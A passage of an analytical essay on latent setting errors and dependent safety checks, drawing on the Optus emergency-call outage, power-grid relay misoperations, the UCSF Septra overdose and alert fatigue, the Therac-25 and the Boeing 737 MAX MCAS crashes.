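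Some of the ten mistakes did involve a failure to follow a process, so the objection goes too far in claiming that none did. Engineers missed meetings they should have attended, and an unjustified label let the change avoid a review. Schott also looked beyond individuals. According to CommsDay, she found that Optus's risk management had historically been weak and short of resources, that internal audits had already identified many of the problems, and that poor morale at Nokia's offshore centre might discourage staff from challenging errors.

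Optus accepted all 21 of her recommendations. Its chairman promised financial penalties for staff and dismissal "in appropriate cases", while the Communication Workers Union argued that senior management was responsible. Optus also restored the 600-second timer and replaced national monitoring of emergency calls with regional monitoring. The case only partly supports the claim that blaming people hides risk in the system, because the review used the language of carelessness and still led to technical repairs.

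In July 2026, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the industry regulator, took Optus Mobile to court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of two legal duties to connect emergency calls, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000. The total covers both duties, so it is not comparable with the 455 failed calls. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties over emergency calls during a November 2023 outage.

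### How a relay setting can lie dormant

Unlike the Optus case, power grids provide a count of how often wrong settings cause trouble. These are the settings of protective relays, which measure the current and voltage on equipment such as a transmission line and compare them with limits an engineer has chosen. If a tree touches the line and the current jumps, the relay signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line within a fraction of a second, without human approval.

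A relay with the wrong limits can work for years without anyone noticing the error. Suppose a line usually carries 400 amps and can safely carry 1,000. An engineer should set the relay to trip at 1,200 amps, but enters 600. Nothing happens, because the current never gets that high. Then a neighbouring line fails on a hot afternoon and its power shifts onto this one. The current rises to 700 amps, which the line could carry safely, but the relay disconnects it when it is most needed. A limit that is too high can also go unnoticed. A relay set to trip at 12,000 amps would cause no trouble until a fault occurred and it failed to respond.

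Routine testing may not find either error. A technician can feed the relay a test current and confirm that it trips at 600 amps, as instructed. Someone has to check the calculation behind the instruction to discover that it is wrong.

The Northeast blackout of 9 November 1965 started with a relay that was set too low. The relay, at the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric plant on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, disconnected one of five lines carrying power towards Toronto, although the line had no fault. Engineers had set the relay in 1963 to trip at about 375 megawatts, well below what the line could carry, and by 1965 growing demand had pushed the flow up to that level. The power shifted to the other four lines, which also disconnected within about three seconds. Electricity that had been flowing towards Toronto then surged into New York State, and the regional grid broke apart. Around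 30 million people lost power, some for as long as 13 hours.

### What the grid figures show

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, uses the term "misoperation" when a protection system fails to act as it should. Usually the system disconnects something unnecessarily, but it may also act too slowly or not at all. NERC tracks each region's misoperation rate, which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines as the number of misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations.

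In 2024, the misoperation rate in western North America was 4.55%, the lowest there in five years, according to the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, the region's reliability body. The rate in the Midwest region was nearly 6%, as Bernhagen reports in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*. ReliabilityFirst, the equivalent body for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states, recorded 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations, or 7.22%. Its rate had been above 11% from 2016 to 2019.

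Incorrect settings were the leading cause of misoperations in the west, at 41%, followed by relay failures and malfunctions at 14%. In the ReliabilityFirst region, however, incorrect settings caused 23 of the 133 misoperations, or about 17%, while relay failures caused 29. Another 15 were "as-left" errors, in which a worker leaves equipment in the wrong condition after a job. In total, ReliabilityFirst attributes 39% of its misoperations to human error and 44% to equipment failure.

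The gap between 41% and 17% overstates the difference between the regions. The west has fewer misoperations overall, so each cause makes up a larger share of them. Incorrect settings caused a misoperation in about 1.9% of all operations in the west and 1.2% in the ReliabilityFirst region. The regions may also classify doubtful cases differently, and ReliabilityFirst could not establish the cause of 15 misoperations.

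These rates do not measure how many relays have wrong settings, because a wrong setting is counted only when grid conditions expose it. The relay at Niagara would not have appeared in such statistics before the evening of the blackout.

Misoperations are common in the more serious disturbances. NERC counted 60 transmission-related events in 2024, of which 34 (57%) involved a misoperation, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*. In 2023, 46 of 70 did. The 57% includes events that a misoperation may have only made worse, not started. Most misoperations do not lead to a blackout like the one in 1965, and NERC found that the grid continued to perform reliably in 2025 (American Public Power Association, 2026). Even so, a NERC working group (2026) plans to report on misoperations every year, and it chose incorrect settings and relay failures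 as the subject of its first report.

### Checking before the change and watching after it

An automated system applies a wrong setting immediately, everywhere that setting has effect. One locked gateway blocked emergency calls across most of Australia's area, and one relay started a chain of failures too fast for any human to respond. Operators watching the grid can limit a slow disturbance but cannot intervene in three seconds, so there is a strong case for putting most of the effort for relays into checking settings beforehand.

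The Optus outage supports that conclusion less strongly. A proper check beforehand would have prevented it, but the company also had almost 14 hours to notice the problem, and the remedy took minutes. If engineers had unlocked the gateway an hour after the first alert, they would have avoided nearly all of the outage. Schott herself called its duration "the real tragedy". Monitoring after a change is a useful defence when harm accumulates slowly and someone can reverse the change. It is less dependable when a wrong setting leaves a system free to choose its next step, because the damage may take a form nobody is watching for. Examples include excessive permissions for an AI agent and an open internet connection in an AI test.

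One standard defence against bad changes is a staged rollout, in which engineers apply a change to a small part of the system first and continue only if it works. Optus and Nokia were already upgrading one firewall at a time, but this gave no protection. The previous upgrades of this type had not used a lock, so their success did not show that using one was safe. The first stage to include the lock was also far too large, since the gateway carried calls from several states. A useful first stage would have moved a small share of callers off the gateway and checked that their emergency calls still connected.

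The procedure also had a nominally independent review. Three people examined it, but all of them worked for Nokia and read the same document, in which nothing indicated that a step was missing. A fourth reviewer in the same position might well have missed it too. A reviewer would have had a better chance of finding the error by tracing what would happen to an emergency call once the gateway was locked, or by comparing the plan with the upgrade of 4 September, because the lock was new. The deeper review might have included these checks, but the people proposing the change had classified it as harmless, which exempted it. A safer rule would base the level of review on what the equipment carries rather than on the proposer's view of the risk.

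After the outage, the regulator ordered Optus to provide information about its testing before system changes (ACMA, *Action on telco consumer protections*, 2026).

Automatic rollback, in which software reverses a change if a measurement gets worse, would probably have helped most. The change was easy to undo, since unlocking the gateway restored service quickly. Choosing the measurement would have been harder. Ordinary calls soon recovered and the national total of emergency calls looked normal, so software monitoring either figure would have left the gateway locked. The rate of failed calls in the checks after the change was a better measurement, provided that nobody had set the software to ignore alarms during maintenance.

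Optus now has a more suitable measurement, emergency test calls. Rue told the senators that by February 2026 it was making about 2,000 a day across small regions. If a fifth of those came from the affected area, there would be one every three to four minutes. If each had a 75% chance of failing, the probability of five in a row connecting would be about one in a thousand, so Optus would almost certainly have had a failed test call within 20 minutes. This assumes that the test equipment behaves like customers' phones, whose behaviour varied widely during the outage.

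It is too early to judge how well these changes work. The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage* reported that another Optus fault disrupted voice calls, including some emergency calls, in several states for 76 minutes on 11 September 2026. This outage was much shorter than the earlier 14-hour one, but the two may have had different causes, so comparing them is a poor test of better monitoring.

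Rollback would not have prevented the 1965 blackout. Raising the relay's limit after the first line disconnected would not have brought back the other four, and crews needed hours to restart power stations and reconnect the region. The setting needed to be corrected earlier, during the two years when it appeared to be working.

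## A hospital overdose that passed every check

A drug order in a modern hospital goes through a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, with software checks along the way, whereas a protective relay acts on a wrong setting without anyone reviewing it first. In 2013, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), an order for 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one passed all of these checks, and a 16-year-old boy swallowed the tablets.

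Robert Wachter, the hospital's chief of hospital medicine, heard about the case in a meeting, interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around it. He was writing about his own employer, which might have made him lenient, but the hospital had decided to discuss the error openly, and his account is unflattering. Other published accounts mostly retell his.

### One tablet for every kilogram

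The boy had a rare genetic disease that affects the bowels and had come in for a routine colonoscopy, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day, and the hospital meant to continue that dose. Wachter explains in a Lean Blog interview, *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), that the doctor placed the order while the computer was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams.

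The intended dose was a single 160 mg tablet, as Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports from a talk by Wachter. The computer treated the entry as 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed. Since each tablet contained 160 mg, that came to one tablet per kilogram, so an order for 38½ tablets implies that he weighed about 38½ kg. At 38.6 kg, for example, the calculation would be:

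- 160 mg per kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg
- 6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

The nearest half tablet is 38½, which many accounts round up to 39.

EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, reports that the unit on the screen defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg. This default makes sense because a small child's safe dose depends on weight, and a doctor may make a mistake calculating it by hand. But this boy was just under the limit and already took a fixed dose. If he had weighed two kilograms more, the unit would have defaulted to milligrams, and the same entry would have ordered one tablet.

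EyeWorld says the pharmacist made the entry, but Wachter, who spoke to both the pharmacist and the doctor, says the doctor did. Either way, it was a configuration error, and the default was a latent condition that made the error easy. Wachter regards the slip as unremarkable and was more interested in the five or six chances the hospital then had to catch it.

### How each check let the dose through

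The software detected the overdose and showed the doctor an alert. She had dozens of unfinished tasks and other sick children to see. She assumed this was another clinically unimportant alert and closed it.

A pharmacist also received an alert and closed it. Four pharmacists were sharing a room that Wachter compares to a motor home, and alerts kept appearing for the other drugs they were handling. A doctor had also approved the order. Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for Lean Blog after reading the book, recalls that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and assumed the odd dose was part of a new research protocol.

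A $7 million robot, which the hospital had installed in 2010, then packed the tablets. Rough Type, the blog of the technology writer Nicholas Carr, quotes Wachter's description of the robot taking drugs from the shelves, sealing them in barcoded packages and binding the packages together on plastic rings. Technicians sorted the packages by destination and did not examine the dose. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because it had paid so much for such an accurate machine.

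The robot again packed exactly what the order specified. But the people it replaced had also noticed when orders looked absurd, though this was probably in nobody's job description. Wachter thinks a technician pouring the tablets from a jar would probably have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist about the order. He can't know that, but it is plausible, because a heap of 38 tablets is much more striking than a number on a screen.

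The nurse who received the packages was young and covering a shift on an unfamiliar floor. She had given this antibiotic before only as a liquid or through a drip. She thought the dose was strange, and GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. According to Graban, she asked the boy, who did not know. She did not want to look foolish, and she did not feel she had permission to stop and question the order. She knew a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved it, and she expected the barcode scan to show whether it was correct.

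When she scanned the first tablet, the system confirmed that the intended dose was 39 tablets and required 38 more scans. Wachter says he did not understand what the barcode check was for until he analysed this case. It confirms that the nurse is giving what the doctor ordered and the pharmacist approved. If she had picked up another patient's tablets by mistake, the scan should have caught it, but it could not show whether the order itself was safe.

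The tablets filled half a cup. Hours later the boy became anxious and mildly confused, with tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

### Who was at fault

An investigator could fairly list four human errors: the doctor's wrong entry, and mistaken approvals by the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse. If the hospital had only dismissed or retrained all three, the next doctor would have faced the same default unit and the same alerts, and the robot would still have packed whatever the order specified. UCSF fired nobody. Seegert reports that it changed both its record system and its procedures.

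Wachter still holds individuals responsible for some failures. In the Lean Blog interview, he describes hospitals where staff clean their hands only half the time they should, despite having a gel dispenser every three feet. Managers called this a system problem, but he thought people were choosing to ignore a reasonable rule. The doctor and the pharmacist in the Septra case also disregarded a safety measure, but nobody could have considered every alert carefully and still done the rest of the job.

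### Thirty thousand alerts a month

In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter reports that doctors at his hospital received 30,000 alerts a month and pharmacists received 160,000. Together, the pharmacists received one every 16 seconds, day and night. If 20 pharmacists had been on duty at all hours, each would have had to handle an alert about every five minutes on top of their main work.

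Those figures cover only pop-up alerts on computer screens. Intensive care monitors, which record heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, produced another 2.5 million alerts a month, or about one a second. One nurse told an interviewer that "silence" would make her worry about a patient.

Seegert reports that the system also could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy, so the warning about a 39-fold overdose looked much like one about a trivial excess. The result is approval fatigue, which also affects people who approve an AI agent's commands and is hard to overcome through effort alone. A doctor who reads every alert closely will spend most of that time on warnings that don't matter, and her patients will wait longer.

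Epic, which supplied the record system, had built in numerous alerts, but hospitals have some say in which ones appear. Boland, a doctor at the Wilmer Eye Institute, told EyeWorld that his institute turns on an alert only for a compelling reason and has worked for more than a decade to keep the number down. Another doctor in the same article said that suppressing a message takes the hospital's analysts significant effort, and that sometimes they can't do it because the drug data come from outside vendors. Some alerts make little sense for eye drops, because the database treats the drops like pills containing the same drug.

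Wachter proposes going through the alerts one by one and removing any that people always dismiss. He argues that an unnecessary alert does harm because it makes people less likely to attend to the next one. (Some process industries limit the number of alarms per operator for similar reasons.) But doctors may dismiss nearly every dose alert and still need the one that warns of a 39-fold overdose. A hospital that judged alerts only by how often people dismissed them might remove that one too. It would be safer to base dose alerts on the size of the excess. A small excess would produce no alert, while a tenfold excess would block the order until a second person had confirmed the dose with the doctor. A block would delay treatment for the occasional patient who needs an unusual dose, but such orders should be rare enough for someone to phone the doctor about each one.

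### What override rates can show

UCSF was not unusual. The largest count comes from two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, where doctors prescribed about 5.1 million medications and the software generated about 4.4 million alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff overrode 95% of them, with no recorded reason for 37.7%. For inpatients, the software generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. At that rate, ordering the dozen or so drugs the boy in San Francisco was taking would have produced almost 40 alerts.

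An override rate of 95% doesn't show how many of the overrides were mistakes. Suppose that software generates 1,000 alerts, of which 50 concern a real danger, and that two doctors each override 950 of them, or 95%. The first reads every alert carefully and acts on exactly the 50 that concern a real danger. The second acts on 50 at random. On average, only two or three of those will concern a real danger, so she overrides about 47 alerts that she should have heeded.

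To tell them apart, someone has to judge whether each override was right, which takes so long that researchers usually review only a small sample. In the Saudi study, they assessed 307 alerts. All 40 warnings about egg allergy were appropriate to display, as were all 16 about an inherited enzyme deficiency that makes certain drugs dangerous. Staff were most often wrong to override warnings about drug allergies, which can cause anything from hives to life-threatening shock. These results show which kinds of alert need attention, but 307 alerts are too few to establish how many of the other overrides were harmful.

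Recent reviews also give no single figure for how many overrides are appropriate. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of warnings about drugs that interact badly with each other. They found high override rates but no consistent measure of alert fatigue, which makes hospitals difficult to compare. They consider overrides without a clinical justification a risk to patients. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a broader review of software that supports clinical decisions, found that override rates varied between studies and that whether an override was appropriate depended largely on the type of alert.

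Recorded reasons don't help much in judging overrides. One doctor told EyeWorld that a particular message requires a justification, and that he or she always enters "Benefit outweighs risk." A manager reading the log would find a reason for every override but could not tell whether the doctor had considered the patient.

There is less evidence that alert fatigue harms patients than the override rates might suggest. EyeWorld quotes a US government patient-safety site as saying that few studies have measured how often it injures them. It also cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths between 2005 and 2010 to staff not heeding alarms on patient monitors. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found moderately strong evidence that ordering drugs by computer, with software that checks the order, reduces medication errors, but weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. For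 systems with improved or better-targeted alerts, the evidence was moderately strong for both outcomes, which is a good reason to fix alerts rather than abandon them.

### When the machine is also wrong

The staff at UCSF dismissed a correct alert. In an older case, operators got used to dismissing messages from a defective machine, the Therac-25. It was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the United States and Canada, and several of them died.

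Operators of the Therac-25 often saw error messages, most of which had nothing to do with the patient's safety. For many of these errors, they could resume treatment by pressing a single key. In 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw the message "Malfunction 54", which did not explain the danger, and pressed the key. The machine had already given the patient an overdose, and it now gave him another. When hospitals asked whether the machine could have overdosed a patient, the manufacturer said it could not.

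The manufacturer was wrong. Faults in the software could cause an overdose, and the machine lacked some of the independent hardware protection that earlier models had. An investigation that stopped at the operator's keystroke would have correctly found that she restarted the treatment, but it would have left the same faults in the other machines. The Therac-25 is stronger evidence than the UCSF case that blaming people can hide risk in the system, because the manufacturer's denials gave hospitals a reason to look elsewhere for the cause.

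### Why extra checks add less than expected

Several checks can fail together because of understaffing, as in the earlier example of three checkers, or because one checker trusts another. If two people work independently and each miss 1% of errors, they should both miss only one error in 10,000. But the earlier approvals helped persuade the nurse at UCSF to set her doubts aside, so her check was not independent.

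The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives engineers who estimate risks at nuclear plants a way to allow for this, called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Let *N* be the probability that the second checker would miss an error when working independently. If the first checker has already missed the error, THERP raises this probability by an amount that depends on how closely the two checkers are linked.

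| Dependence | Probability that the second check fails after the first has failed | If *N* is 1% | Both miss, if the first also misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | about 6% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | about 15% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Low dependence moves the second checker's miss rate one-twentieth of the way from *N* to certain failure, moderate dependence one-seventh of the way, and high dependence halfway. With high dependence and an *N* of 0.01, the second checker's miss rate is (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.505. Multiplying by the first checker's miss rate of 0.01 gives 0.00505, so both checkers miss about 1 error in 200. This is about 50 times worse than two independent checks, and only about twice as good as a single check.

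High dependence also makes it nearly pointless to improve the second checker. Suppose training cuts that person's own miss rate from 1% to 0.1%. If the checks are independent, the two people together miss one error in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000. Under high dependence they still miss about one in 200, because the second checker's main weakness is trust in the first. Adding a third person instead, who relies on the second to the same degree, reduces the rate only to about one in 390. If all the checks were independent, a third checker with a 1% miss rate would reduce it from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

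The fractions in THERP are not measurements. The handbook gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, and the analyst still has to judge which level of dependence applies. The figure of 1 in 200 therefore illustrates how quickly dependence can reduce a margin of safety, and does not estimate how often hospitals overdose patients. The Septra case cannot provide that estimate either, because the same doctors, pharmacists and nurses presumably stopped other bad orders that no book describes.

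Even so, few of the checks could have worked. The robot and the barcode could not detect a wrong order, and the many needless alerts weakened both the doctor's and the pharmacist's checks. The nurse was the only remaining check, and the barcode scan strengthened her trust in the order.

A more independent check would use information that the earlier ones did not. Software could have compared the order with the boy's home dose, which Wachter says everybody knew was one tablet twice a day. The technician with the jar would also have been a fairly independent check, because he or she would have seen the actual tablets. Wachter suggests something similar for intensive care, where a child brushing his teeth can make a monitor register a heart rate of 200. If the machines shared their readings, software could detect that the blood pressure had not changed and suppress the false alarm.

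Independence also requires that people feel able to disagree. Wachter wants hospitals to adopt a factory rule that lets anyone stop the line when something looks wrong, without being punished. The nurse was rightly suspicious and needed someone to act on it with her. Such a rule might have helped her more than another alert, but it would not have helped the doctor and the pharmacist, who suspected too little to stop.

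Wachter still thinks that patients are far safer with computers than without them, as he said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). He wants the companies that make medical software to involve doctors and nurses much more in its design. His model was Boeing, where he met the engineers who had designed the 777's cockpit computer. They told him they would never release a cockpit before pilots had spent thousands of hours testing it while the engineers sat behind them and watched.

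## The Boeing 737 MAX and the pilot as backup

Wachter admired Boeing for letting pilots try out the 777's cockpit for thousands of hours. For a later aircraft, the 737 MAX, Boeing also used a simulator to test how pilots would cope if an automatic trim system wrongly pushed the nose down. But the simulation left out the alarms that a real fault would set off at the same time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Flight Safety Foundation's *‘A Gap’* records the combined death toll of 346. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor caused the trim system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated such a failure as fairly mild because it expected pilots to counter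 it within seconds.

### How the trim system worked

The 737 MAX is an updated 737-800 with larger engines. During early design work, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, MCAS also had a commercial purpose, which was to make the MAX handle so much like the previous model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

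MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, the software moved the stabiliser. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. Each of the two flight control computers read the sensor on its own side, and the computers alternated running MCAS from one flight to the next. A false reading from the sensor in use was therefore enough to activate MCAS.

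MCAS is a rare case of an automated system whose authority can be measured, in degrees of stabiliser movement. In the original design, it could turn the stabiliser by up to 0.6° at a time, out of a possible 4.2° in the nose-down direction. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed a larger correction at low speeds. This reduced the number of uncorrected activations needed to turn the stabiliser fully nose-down from seven to two.

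The higher limit also made delay more dangerous. KNKT gives the speed of the movement as 0.81° in three seconds. At that rate, MCAS would have stopped at the old limit after just over two seconds, but it could continue for about nine seconds under the new one.

Boeing reviewed its assessment of the hazard after the change but did not update some documents, including the safety assessment for the stabiliser. It briefed the flight-test staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and sent the agency a revised description of the system. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may still not have known about the larger movement.

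Investigators differ on how thoroughly Boeing tested the revised MCAS. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the revision, and Boeing kept the same rating. KNKT found that simulator tests of a runaway MCAS went only to 0.6°, never to 2.5°. Both accounts could be true if the re-evaluation did not include a failure to the full 2.5° at low speed.

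### How the assumed pilot lowered the rating

Aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a more severe failure must be rarer. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which meant that it might make the aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work. Its reasoning, as the two investigations describe it, went as follows:

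1. If the stabiliser moves by itself, the pilots will notice the trim wheel turning in the cockpit, the nose dropping or the control column getting heavier.
2. They will respond within three seconds by pulling back on the column, and will then use the trim switches to remove the remaining force.
3. If the movement continues, they will recognise a "runaway stabiliser", an emergency for which they already have a memorised procedure, and turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches.
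4. The failure will therefore do no worse than add to their workload, so it is major.
5. A major failure does not require the detailed analyses that trace how the failure of each component could affect the aircraft.
6. One sensor is reliable enough for a major failure, so MCAS does not need a second.
7. Since pilots can deal with the failure using a procedure they already know, the flight manual does not need to mention MCAS.

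The last step undermined the first three, because pilots who had never heard of MCAS would find it harder to work out why the nose kept dropping. Boeing began proposing to leave MCAS out of the manual in March 2016, the same month it decided to extend the system to low speeds. The FAA agreed to leave it out.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. KNKT also describes FAA guidance on testing autopilot faults, under which a test pilot in a climb or in cruise should wait at least three seconds after recognising the fault before starting to recover, which makes the test harder. In the MCAS assessment, however, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds.

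KNKT argued that a single sensor would have been too unreliable if Boeing had rated the failure as hazardous. It estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. Each aircraft has two sensors, so one failure amounts to one per million sensor-hours, ten times the permitted rate. However, this failure rate is based on a single event. Boeing's longer record for the 737 shows 25 false stall warnings, most of them due to these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million hours, close to the limit.

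The reliability figures alone might therefore have allowed one sensor even under the higher rating. But that rating would also have required Boeing to do the detailed analyses in step 5, which KNKT thought would have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

### What happened in the cockpits

For its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause the movement. The test pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the pilots received warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

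The day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, the same fault occurred on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. The captain realised that his instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, then pointed out that the aircraft was diving. MCAS activated 12 times before the captain used the cutout switches, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the problem began. When he turned the electric trim back on, the nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel.

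That flight had an extra pair of eyes, which is relevant to proposals to reduce airline crews from two pilots to one.

The next morning's crew, on flight 610, had no third pilot, and the maintenance log did not include what the previous crew had done. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, faster than Boeing had assumed. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds, and at the second activation he took eight seconds to use them. KNKT explains that he was reacting to the weight of the column and had not recognised a trim failure.

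The crew then extended the flaps for nearly two minutes. This stopped MCAS, but they had no way of knowing why. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered each activation and kept control, then handed over to the first officer, whose trim corrections were too short. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived.

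On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure. An internal FAA analysis dated 3 December estimated that, without a correction, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft, or roughly one every two or three years. A congressional committee made the analysis public a year later. While Boeing prepared new software, the FAA let the MAX keep flying and relied on pilots to follow the procedure.

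The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches but still crashed. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor read 59° higher than the right one. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, and they found that the manual trim was not working. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim briefly worked again, which suggests that somebody had switched it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

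### The case against the pilots and mechanics

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said in April 2019 that the pilots had not always completely followed the procedures. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transport committee, told a hearing the next month that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

In its final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau blamed the crash on "uncommanded" inputs from MCAS, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). The NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down but argued that a crew following the existing procedures could still have recovered the aircraft. The Ethiopian bureau also found that the thrust levers stayed at the take-off setting, FlightGlobal reports. High speed increases the air load on the stabiliser and makes the manual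 trim wheel harder to turn, so the thrust setting may have removed the crew's best remaining option.

The French accident bureau agreed with the American investigators. The bureau said in a statement (BEA, 2023) that both agencies had asked Ethiopia to analyse the crew's performance better and had not been satisfied with the changes. They also thought that a bird had probably struck the sensor, whereas Ethiopia suspected a production defect. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, accused the Ethiopian bureau of trying to hide failings by the crew and the airline, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role than the design and certification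 mistakes.

People also made serious errors in the Lion Air case, many of them before the flight. A repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated the replacement sensor by about 21° in 2017. KNKT thought a switch on the test equipment might have been in the wrong position, and the company had no written instructions for using the equipment.

An engineer in Denpasar fitted the sensor and reported that it had passed its installation test, but the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft. When the NTSB and Boeing later ran the same test on a badly misaligned sensor, the sensor failed, so a correct test should have caught the misalignment.

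The captain of the previous flight reported that the instruments disagreed but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches, so the mechanics in Jakarta looked for the wrong fault. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* adds that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs and that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults.

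On the last flight, the first officer struggled to find the right checklist, a weakness that had already appeared in his training. The captain did not tell the first officer how much trim he was using to keep the aircraft level. Neither pilot declared an emergency, and the controller, unaware of how serious the problem was, gave them eight heading changes.

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in chronological order, not order of importance. Five concern the aircraft's design, certification and documentation. The other four are the miscalibrated sensor, the doubtful installation test, the incomplete log entries and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. KNKT's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said after the report came out that "everything points back to the manufacturer" (*Damning report issued Lion Air crash*, The Phnom Penh Post), but his agency's list is more balanced.

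### What the pilots' mistakes leave unexplained

A miscalibrated sensor and an incomplete log can't explain why a false reading was so dangerous on this aircraft. Boeing gave KNKT a list of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated. Only one, the Lion Air flight before the crash, involved a MAX. On the other 29 flights, 21 crews turned back, three diverted, four continued to their destination, and one crew's decision is unknown. The list leaves out Lion Air 610, so it may not be complete. It still shows that many crews on other models coped with the warning when MCAS was not also pushing the nose down.

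The pilot-error explanation also assumes that pilots could easily recognise that the procedure applied. A typical runaway stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS moved it for up to about nine seconds, stopped when the pilot used the trim switches and started again after a pause. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted nose-down trim, but Boeing had to disable this protection while MCAS was operating. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel.

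Another fault had disabled a warning that should appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Boeing had intended the MAX to have this warning, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed its absence before the aircraft entered service. It might have helped the mechanics as much as the pilots, because it would have identified the sensors as a likely source of the problem.

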